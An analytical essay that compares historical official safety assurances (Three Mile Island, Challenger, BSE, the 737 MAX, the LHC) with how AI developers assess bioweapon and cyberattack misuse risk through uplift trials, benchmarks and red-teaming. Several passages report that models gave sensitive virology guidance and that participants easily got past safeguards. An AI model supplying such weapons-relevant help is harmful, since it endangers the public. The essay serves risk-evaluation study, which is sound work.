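The critics and the industry also disagree about whether old reactors are a fair guide to new ones. Raju mainly disputes the makers' predictions for recent designs, such as seven core-damage accidents in ten million reactor-years for Areva's EPR. The observed rate is more than 700 times higher, but none of the reactors that melted was an EPR. Raju still rejects the predictions after allowing for exponential improvement in safety over time. Visualizing Energy objects that most of the accidents happened in the industry's early years, and that core damage in American reactors became five times less frequent between 1992 and 2005.

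The fairest test of the 1975 figure uses only the plants it described, which were American and water-cooled. They have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. If the risk was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was nearly one in five, so the figure may have been about right for them. There is no comparable operating record to test the far lower predictions for newer designs. For a world fleet of 400 reactors, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) gives one major accident every 25 years based on past events, but one every 2,500 years based on the models.

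### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight. In January 1986, on the programme's 25th mission, Challenger broke up shortly after launch and all seven people aboard died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated, observed in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' number meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The working engineers gave him figures nearer one in 100.

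A risk of one in 100,000 per flight would mean a one in 4,000 chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights, while the engineers' estimate of one in 100 would mean a 22% chance. By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or one in 68, which was close to the engineers' estimate.

The managers had better evidence available. A range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about one in 25. He thought that with great care, mature rockets might fail slightly less often than one in 100. NASA replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". It preferred engineering judgement to statistics. But the manufacturer's engineers estimated one failure in 10,000 for the main engines and NASA's own engineers estimated one in 300, while their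 managers again said one in 100,000.

Challenger was lost because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and on earlier flights the gas had eroded some of them. The designers had intended no erosion. But in one case the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the design has failed. Officials nevertheless treated each flight that survived erosion as a reason to accept it on the next.

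NASA's standard for engine turbine blades slipped in the same way. US aviation authorities count a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken one, which allowed it to report that no engine had failed.

NASA treated the Shuttle's flight software differently. An independent group tested every release as a suspicious customer would, and NASA investigated each of the about six errors found at that stage as a serious event. Feynman judged this system to be of the highest quality, but he noted that managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests because they were expensive and nothing had gone wrong.

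### British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1988 the government set up a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. None of its four members had active research experience of this family of diseases, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*. In 1989 they concluded that BSE was "most unlikely" to affect human health, without putting a number on the risk. They reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for centuries without any known harm to people. They also warned that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

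The public soon stopped hearing that warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter to show his confidence in beef, as The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* recalls. By September 1994 new research had significantly changed the scientific view of the danger to humans. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* describes how the assurances continued anyway, sometimes without qualification. One witness called this "leaning into the wind", meaning an attempt to balance alarmist press coverage. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

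The public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in 2000. Brown (2000), in *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report*, quoted to Parliament its central finding that the government had not lied. The government had believed the risk was remote and had worried most about an overreaction, but its campaign of reassurance was a mistake and left people feeling betrayed. The BSE Inquiry (2000) also found that officials had not hidden the new research, but had never told the public that the likelihood of human infection now looked different. According to *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), the inquiry faulted two successive chief medical officers for giving the impression that beef carried no risk.

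It may have been reasonable to call the risk "remote" in 1989, and the death toll is far below what many people feared in 1996. The worse failure was to keep repeating that judgement after the evidence for it had weakened.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high, and one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to notice and take over, and the FAA assumed in its guidance that they would react within four seconds.

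Boeing had evidence against this assumption. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the staff of the Democratic majority, cites at least six internal Boeing documents that mention the test. The staff found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about it. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

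On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the correct procedure, and in December it estimated the remaining risk. Assuming that one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly, it expected more than 15 further fatal crashes, with over 2,900 deaths, during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if the software wasn't fixed. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, expected by July 2019.

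An estimate of 15 crashes over 30 years was not low, but the risk over a few months could look small. Spread evenly across the fleet and the 30 years, it is about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying, so the chance of another crash before July was roughly 2%, assuming one pilot in a hundred would fail. If one in ten would fail, the chance was about 20%. The committee's staff thought the FAA had greatly overestimated the pilots, because Boeing's own pilots had failed the test.

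In February 2019 FAA officials told the committee's leaders that the Indonesian crash was a "one-off". On 10 March a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. According to Aerospace America, the FAA's administrator later defended the decision by saying the agency had believed its directive would be enough. The committee's staff blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA's overly close relationship with the company. When an expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later reviewed the FAA's method, the agency declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

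### The Large Hadron Collider

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that could swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, asked five physicists, most of them on its own staff, to examine the danger. In 2008 they concluded that there was no basis for concern, an assurance as absolute as any that British ministers gave about the safety of beef.

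They had much stronger grounds, however. Particles from space, known as cosmic rays, constantly strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the collider's beams. The group estimates that these collisions have already matched about 100,000 complete collider programmes on this planet. The argument from the Earth's survival doesn't depend on a theory of what the collisions produce or on confidence in CERN's engineering.

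Critics found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument for the collider's safety. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it would pass straight through the Earth, but the collider's beams meet head-on and might produce one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this objection in a paper on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes were dangerous, cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be very old. A committee of outside scientists that advises CERN then reviewed the safety report and endorsed it. Ord and colleagues, who used the collider as their main example of argument error, judged the case for its safety thorough but not infallible.

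The Large Hadron Collider has run at high energy since 2010 without harm. This record supports the safety assurance less than it seems to, because nobody would have survived a catastrophe to record it. The better reason to believe the assurance is that any competent physicist could check the argument in advance against observations of stars, which CERN did not control.

### The assurances nobody remembers

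The four cases are famous because the assurances failed, so they cannot show how often official assurances fail. Suppose governments and companies had issued 1,000 such assurances and 990 had held. The other ten would have led to inquiries, books and films, and someone who learned the subject from these would think official assurances worthless, even though 99% had held. The real proportion is unknown because nobody has compiled the full list.

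People quickly forget low-risk assurances when nothing goes wrong. In August 1999 NASA's Cassini probe flew past the Earth on its way to Saturn with about 33 kilograms of plutonium on board. Protesters feared a crash, and NASA put the chance of accidental re-entry at less than one in a million. The probe passed safely, and few people now remember the dispute. But a safe flyby would have been almost certain even if the true risk had been one in a thousand, so an assurance can hold even when the estimate behind it is badly wrong. Similarly, the Shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger did not show that its managers had judged the risk correctly.

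Hindsight also affects what people learn from the failures. Investigators who know that a project failed look for ignored warnings and usually find some. Engineers probably write worried memos about many projects that turn out well, but few people go back to read those. The reactor counts avoid this problem because they include every year of operation, good or bad. The Shuttle's software also helps because it allows a comparison within one agency.

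### What separated the good assurances from the bad

In these cases, whether other people could check the reasoning mattered more than whether the assessors were outsiders. Rasmussen was a university professor and Southwood's group came from outside the ministry, while most of the physicists who cleared the collider worked for CERN. Lewis and colleagues described the reactor study as nearly a foot thick and so badly organised that reviewers could not follow a calculation from start to finish. Much of the expertise needed to review it was in the reactor industry. One company that examined the draft listed 45 deficiencies and judged that 34 remained in the final version.

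Stating uncertainty did not guarantee a reliable assurance either. Rasmussen's team printed error bounds, but they were too narrow. Southwood's group gave a proper warning, but ministers left it out when they repeated the group's conclusion. A caveat in a technical document protects the public only if the people who repeat the conclusion include the caveat. The collider group expressed almost no doubt and was right.

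The cases differ more clearly in how organisations treated unwelcome evidence. In the Shuttle, BSE and 737 MAX cases, people inside the responsible organisations had evidence against the assurance before the worst harm occurred: eroded O-rings, the 1994 research and a failed simulator test. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. By contrast, the collider's critics prompted a new calculation, and NASA's software testers were there to find errors.

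Some of the failures lay outside the assessors' models, the danger the argument-error formula describes. BSE did not behave like scrapie, and one tsunami could disable a dozen generators. Other failures involved risks or assumptions that the assessors had written down. Rasmussen's trees included the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, and the FAA stated its assumption about pilots as a number. Before trusting a low figure, an outsider should therefore ask what evidence supports the model's assumptions, as well as what the model leaves out.

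### Where the comparison with AI misuse breaks down

Misuse differs from reactor accidents, O-ring failures and cattle diseases because an attacker can seek out weaknesses, such as the position of the generators at Fukushima, and can look for another way in after failing once. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its calculations for this sort of reason. Lewis and colleagues, who criticised much else in the team's work, called the omission "deliberate, and proper", because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. Developers who rate the risk of catastrophic misuse are attempting a kind of estimate that the founders of reactor risk analysis declined to make.

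AI companies also have far less experience to draw on than the nuclear industry. Nobody could test that industry's predictions until it had accumulated more than 15,000 reactor-years and several cores had melted, and experts still disagree about how many meltdowns to count. AI companies have about six system-years and no catastrophes. Reactor engineers could at least measure how often pumps and valves fail, but no such failure rate exists for a novice trying to learn laboratory skills from a chatbot. AI companies also can't use the argument made for the collider, that similar events had already occurred in nature without disaster, because nothing in nature is equivalent to giving millions of people a capable model.

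The 737 MAX is a closer parallel to AI in one respect. Boeing completed its analysis of possible failures, then changed the MCAS flight-control software during flight testing and decided that it did not need to repeat the analysis. AI developers must also decide whether to repeat their risk analysis for every new model.

The AI companies compare well with the earlier cases in how quickly they disclose that a risk looks higher. British officials took 18 months after the science changed in September 1994 to tell the public that beef might be dangerous. Anthropic published its higher rating for known weapons within seven months of the lower one, although no catastrophe had forced it to.

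## Controlled trials of whether AI helps novices

Uplift trials are the closest equivalent for AI misuse to measured failure rates for pumps and valves. In these trials, researchers set a task that resembles part of a weapons project and compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. Several trials have found no significant benefit from the model, and developers have used these findings to support low risk ratings.

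### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with little training in biology and assign them to two groups at random, so that the groups are likely to be similar in ability. Both groups can use the internet, but the control group can't use chatbots. The other group also gets one or more AI models, preferably without safeguards, because refusals would hide what the models can do. Both groups then do the same task. In a planning trial they write a plan, and in a laboratory trial they do practical work with harmless materials. Graders should not know which participants had a model.

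The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the model group's success rate divided by the control group's. If 20% of the model group and 10% of the control group succeed, the ratio is 2. Chance alone produces some difference between groups, so researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios consistent with the data. If that range includes 1, the ratio at which the model has no effect, the difference is not statistically significant and the trial has a null result.

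A null result may mean that the model doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to tell. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a trial has 90% power to detect a doubling of the success rate and finds no effect, that is good evidence against a doubling. A trial with 36% power would miss a real doubling about two times out of three. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates helps to distinguish these cases. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 suggests that any effect is small. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 3, the model could have cut the success rate to a fifth or tripled it.

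An AI developer usually hopes that its model gives no uplift, so a small, inconclusive trial is convenient for it. Under the same statistical conventions, such a trial does not help a drug company, which has to show that its drug works.

### The early planning studies

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a comparison of 15 teams that planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and some also using AI models from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time). The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) summarise both studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework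 for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and complain that such work lacked clear criteria for what counts as uplift. The models tested are now more than three years old, so neither result is much evidence about current ones.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic set a threshold ratio of 2.8 for its 2025 bioweapon-planning trial. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet (63% against 25%), though all of them made critical errors. Anthropic reported each average plus or minus 13 points, and each group had only eight to ten people.

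The uncertainty in the Opus 4 score is enough to put the ratio on either side of the threshold:

(63 − 13) ÷ 25 = 2.0

(63 + 13) ÷ 25 ≈ 3.0

This calculation wrongly treats the control group's 25% average as exact. Anthropic does not explain in its account of the trial what the plus or minus 13 means. If it is a 95% confidence interval, allowing for the uncertainty in both averages widens the ratio's range to about 1.4 to 4.4. If it is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores varied, the averages are more precise, and with nine people per group the range would be about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges contain the threshold of 2.8, so the trial does not show whether Opus 4 was above or below it. Anthropic sensibly applied the stricter protections anyway.

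The company also decided that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.7, did not need those protections. The same two readings give ranges of roughly 0.9 to 3.0 and 1.2 to 2.5, and only the second stays below the threshold. The trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one. The trial alone was weak support for the decision, but other tests also supported it, including three days of probing by biosecurity staff at Deloitte.

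Anthropic also said that a ratio of 5 would create "significant additional risk". No model could have reached that ratio in this trial, because the controls scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, since the largest possible gain was 75.

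The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with publishing a trial. It listed none for OpenAI, so it evidently left out the older GPT-4 study.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Having a good plan doesn't mean someone can carry it out. The best evidence on this comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, each worked alone in a laboratory over eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-six had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

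The participants used a harmless stand-in to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which of the supplies to use. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered before the trial began, was completing all three of the tasks that formed the core sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

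Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%):

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

The group with access to the models had a slightly lower success rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

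The trial had too few participants because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate the internet group achieved, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

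The researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit is 85.5%. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than a registered result, but it uses far more of the evidence than a comparison based on nine successes.

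Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the controls, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The steps follow one another, so a group that leads at one will tend to lead at the next.

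The participants were not very impressed with the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, because the trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists in two months, but leaves open whether they gave a smaller advantage.

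### A fourfold gain at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reported a very different result. The novices worked only at a computer, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

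The study had 57 participants. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Much of the evidence therefore comes from many answers by only these ten people. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each. Some participants had experience writing prompts for models, and a few found some of the questions online. Everyone knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. These weaknesses make the exact figure doubtful but probably can't explain a fourfold difference.

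Safeguards did little to hold the participants back. Nearly 90% of them reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models of about the same age, so progress in AI does not explain the gap. Chance probably doesn't explain it either, because the pooled range from the laboratory study ends at 2.62 and the range from the computer study begins at 2.63, although the two ratios measure different things.

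The most likely explanation is that in a task done at a computer, a model's answer can be the finished product. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so many participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. Their study therefore largely measured the models' knowledge. In a laboratory, someone with the right answer still has to keep cells alive, handle tiny volumes of liquid and notice when something has gone wrong. Beginners may not recognise a bad instruction until the experiment fails days later.

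The control groups also differed in how much they could learn without a model. In the laboratory trial, the control group had eight weeks of internet access and could watch videos of the techniques, which left less for a model to add. The computer problems required specialist knowledge that is harder to find with a search engine in a few hours.

The models may also have mainly helped people who get stuck early, many of whom would still fail at a later step. Someone with the patience and manual skill to finish the laboratory work might have found the right method online anyway. This would explain why the model group got further in the laboratory without finishing more often, though Active Site did not test the idea directly.

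A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also separates digital analysis from physical work. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues did not find this pattern among their participants, but they could check only the cell-growing task, and everyone in the trial was close to a beginner.

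### Newer trials and older models

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran the largest planning trial, published in July 2026. It had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned an attack with an unnamed pre-release model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to revise the plan. The model gave no material uplift for biological weapons. It gave material uplift for radiological weapons, but the researchers report that later mitigations removed the effect. The radiological result makes the biological one somewhat more convincing, because it shows that the method could detect uplift.

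However, the researchers defined material uplift strictly. An improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, amount to at least a tenth of the scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Each requirement makes a false alarm less likely but a missed danger more likely, and with bioweapons a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

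The experts who marked the plans also disagreed widely. Scientific experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while experts in terrorist operations gave them 19.6%. The researchers used the lower figure to judge whether the model was reliable enough to be dangerous, and it fell below their threshold of 4%. This choice can be defended, since an attack can fail on either the science or the operation, but the higher figure is well above the threshold.

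Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial. Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Ten used the company's own model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model from China. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

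Reflection AI concluded from this that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group that used only the internet and so could not measure uplift. The comparison between the two models is also weak. If one novice in ten could get a high score with Beam, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten people tested did. Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and that the difference was not statistically significant. It treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several when it rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

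| Trial | Participants | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, planning | 100 | GPT-4 (2023) | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, planning | 8 to 10 per group | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2.53 times the controls' score |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 | Mid-2025 | 0.79 times the controls' completion rate; pooled estimate 1.42 |
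| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 | Mostly first half of 2025 | 4.16 times the controls' accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues, planning | 527, of whom 139 on biology | Unnamed pre-release model | No material uplift in biology |
| Reflection AI, planning | 20 | Beam and Kimi K3 (2026) | Median of zero with both; no internet-only group |

As of December 2026, the models tested in the three most informative results on biology (Anthropic's, Active Site's and the computer study) are about a year and a half old. Developers have since released several generations of models that score higher on biology tests. The claims that matter now are about models from autumn 2026, such as Claude Mythos 5.1, and a null result from 2025 may not hold for them.

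In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarized what Claude Opus 4.6 could do by reusing the 63% that trial participants had scored with Opus 4, and noted that it had not repeated the trial. It keeps these expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections. This is reasonable for choosing safeguards, since the company already assumes that its strongest models could help a novice, but it leaves outsiders without a measure of how much those models help. Anthropic did run trials in 2026 with PhD-level biologists, who wrote better plans with its models than with the internet alone, but they already had much of the knowledge that a novice lacks.

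Trials are slow. According to the METR account, the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. The author recommends running a large trial about twice a year, separately from any model's release, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run for each release. He adds that this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. The developer of an open-weight model such as Beam can't do that after release, so it needs the evidence beforehand.

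### One determined person

Even a large trial of the newest models would measure an average across volunteers, whereas one unusual person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that one novice in 1,000 could complete some dangerous project with the internet alone, and one in 100 could do it with a model, a tenfold uplift. If 100 novices a year made a serious attempt, the expected number of successes would rise from one every ten years to one every year.

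A trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly miss this tenfold uplift. There would be a 43% chance that nobody in either group succeeded. If nobody in the control group succeeded, five people in the model group would have to succeed for the result to be statistically significant, and the chance of that is about one in 1,000. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the uplift.

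Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring progress through the intermediate steps, which many more people complete. But they then learn most about the easier steps, and the hardest ones may be what stops an attacker. Average scores can also hide the people who matter most when assessing the danger. The participant who scored 56 in Reflection AI's trial was an outlier who complicated the statistics, but a risk assessor would want to know how that person got that score.

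A determined attacker could also work for a year, rather than the eight weeks the paid volunteers had, and learn to use the models well. Active Site's participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be a good way to ask why an experiment has failed. But on the cell-growing task, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

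Determination would also help an attacker who had no AI model. Someone willing to spend a year on textbooks and failed experiments might need a chatbot less than a trial volunteer does, so AI could help that person less than it helps the average volunteer, even though that person is more dangerous.

Active Site also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, who would have to obtain an equipped laboratory and the materials without attracting attention. It supplied both, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. According to the METR account, nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

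The link between uplift and catastrophe is also uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift.

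## Tests of models and of their safeguards

Trials with volunteers take months, so developers mostly rely on tests they can run on a new model in days or weeks. An inability argument depends on tests of what the model can do, while a safeguards argument depends on tests of how hard the model's protections are to defeat.

### Question sets, agent tasks and red teams

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a set of questions that software can grade. Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' tests for biological risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found nothing published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek to show that they had tested for biological risk.

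An agent task gives the model tools, such as a web browser, and a job with many steps. These tasks suit cybersecurity better than biology, because a model can carry out a whole simulated break-in on a computer but can't grow cells. According to Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in simulated attacks that plant malicious code in software other people use.

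Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists question the model and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. Specialists can notice errors that an automatic grader would miss, but the result depends on which specialists take part. Ho and Berg note that OpenAI described biological red-teaming of its o3 model without saying whether the testers were experts.

A developer can rule out a danger by choosing a task that any dangerous model could do and showing that its own model can't do it. To confirm the danger, the developer would have to show that the model's help is enough for someone to build a weapon, and nobody can run that test. In practice, developers treat a model as dangerous if they can't rule the danger out. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe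 biological harm.

The same happened with GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "Critical", the highest level of danger in its framework. When OpenAI released the model in September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

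The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), created by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is probably the most informative public question set on biological weapons. Its questions are about how to fix laboratory work with viruses when it goes wrong, and they often include a picture. SecureBio tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. In the recommended format, the test-taker must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, so guessing rarely works.

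Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In June 2025 the best model, o3, scored 43.8%.

o3's VCT score doesn't make it twice as good a virologist as the experts. Ho and Berg note that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. Whether a model is better than experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. The VCT figure is an average of individual experts' scores. OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile expert for some of its own biology tests, and for another it uses the most common answer among a group of experts, which is right 80% of the time.

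Developers still use the VCT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes the test in its evidence on known weapons. In November 2026 Reflection AI used a text-only version for its Beam model, which left out 172 of the 279 questions. On the remaining 107, a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, compared with about six on the full set. A text-only score is also not directly comparable with the virologists' 22.1%, because the full test includes pictures.

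A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The practical maximum is usually a little below 100%, because some questions contain mistakes. Ho and Berg found that most public biology question sets had saturated quickly. In early 2023 models mostly scored below experts, but two years later they scored clearly above them.

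The VCT was an exception in June 2025. Anthropic had described it as saturated because models beat the experts, but Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake because a score of 43.8% leaves plenty of room for improvement. Once models pass the experts, a test does little to rule out danger, but it can still track progress until it saturates.

Developers replace saturated tests with harder ones, which makes it hard to track a risk over time. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that readers generally can't compare its latest safety scores with those in older cards, because the graders, data and policies have changed.

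### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Ho and Berg's main conclusion is that low scores on these question sets are more informative than high ones. A model that does badly probably adds little to the risk. A high score is "highly ambiguous", because a model might answer every question correctly and still be unable to get a beginner through months of laboratory work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. A dangerous model would get a high score 95% of the time, and a harmless one would get a high score 60% of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 3%:

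(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.03

After a high score, it rises only to about 28%:

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28

High scores are weak evidence partly because the questions are artificial. In ProtocolQA, a widely used set, models must find errors that were inserted into published laboratory protocols for the test, but a real attacker could read the correct protocol. Question sets also can't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory, although people who worry more about AI reply that many people already have that access.

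Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to adopt stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger either.

A low score is reassuring only for a short time. In August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues) reported that the OpenAI models it tested scored zero in simulated network attacks unless given hints. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released a model that met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

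### The argument that models are already dangerous

Brent and McKelvey, two researchers at RAND, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that the usual tests are falsely reassuring and that developers exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. They held long dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon.

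They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. They think his success shows that written instructions can cover most of what a determined person needs, and that models can supply such instructions.

Ho and Berg distrust the existing question sets because they think a model can pass them without being much help in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey also distrust the sets, because they think developers use them, together with the belief in tacit knowledge, to dismiss a danger that already exists.

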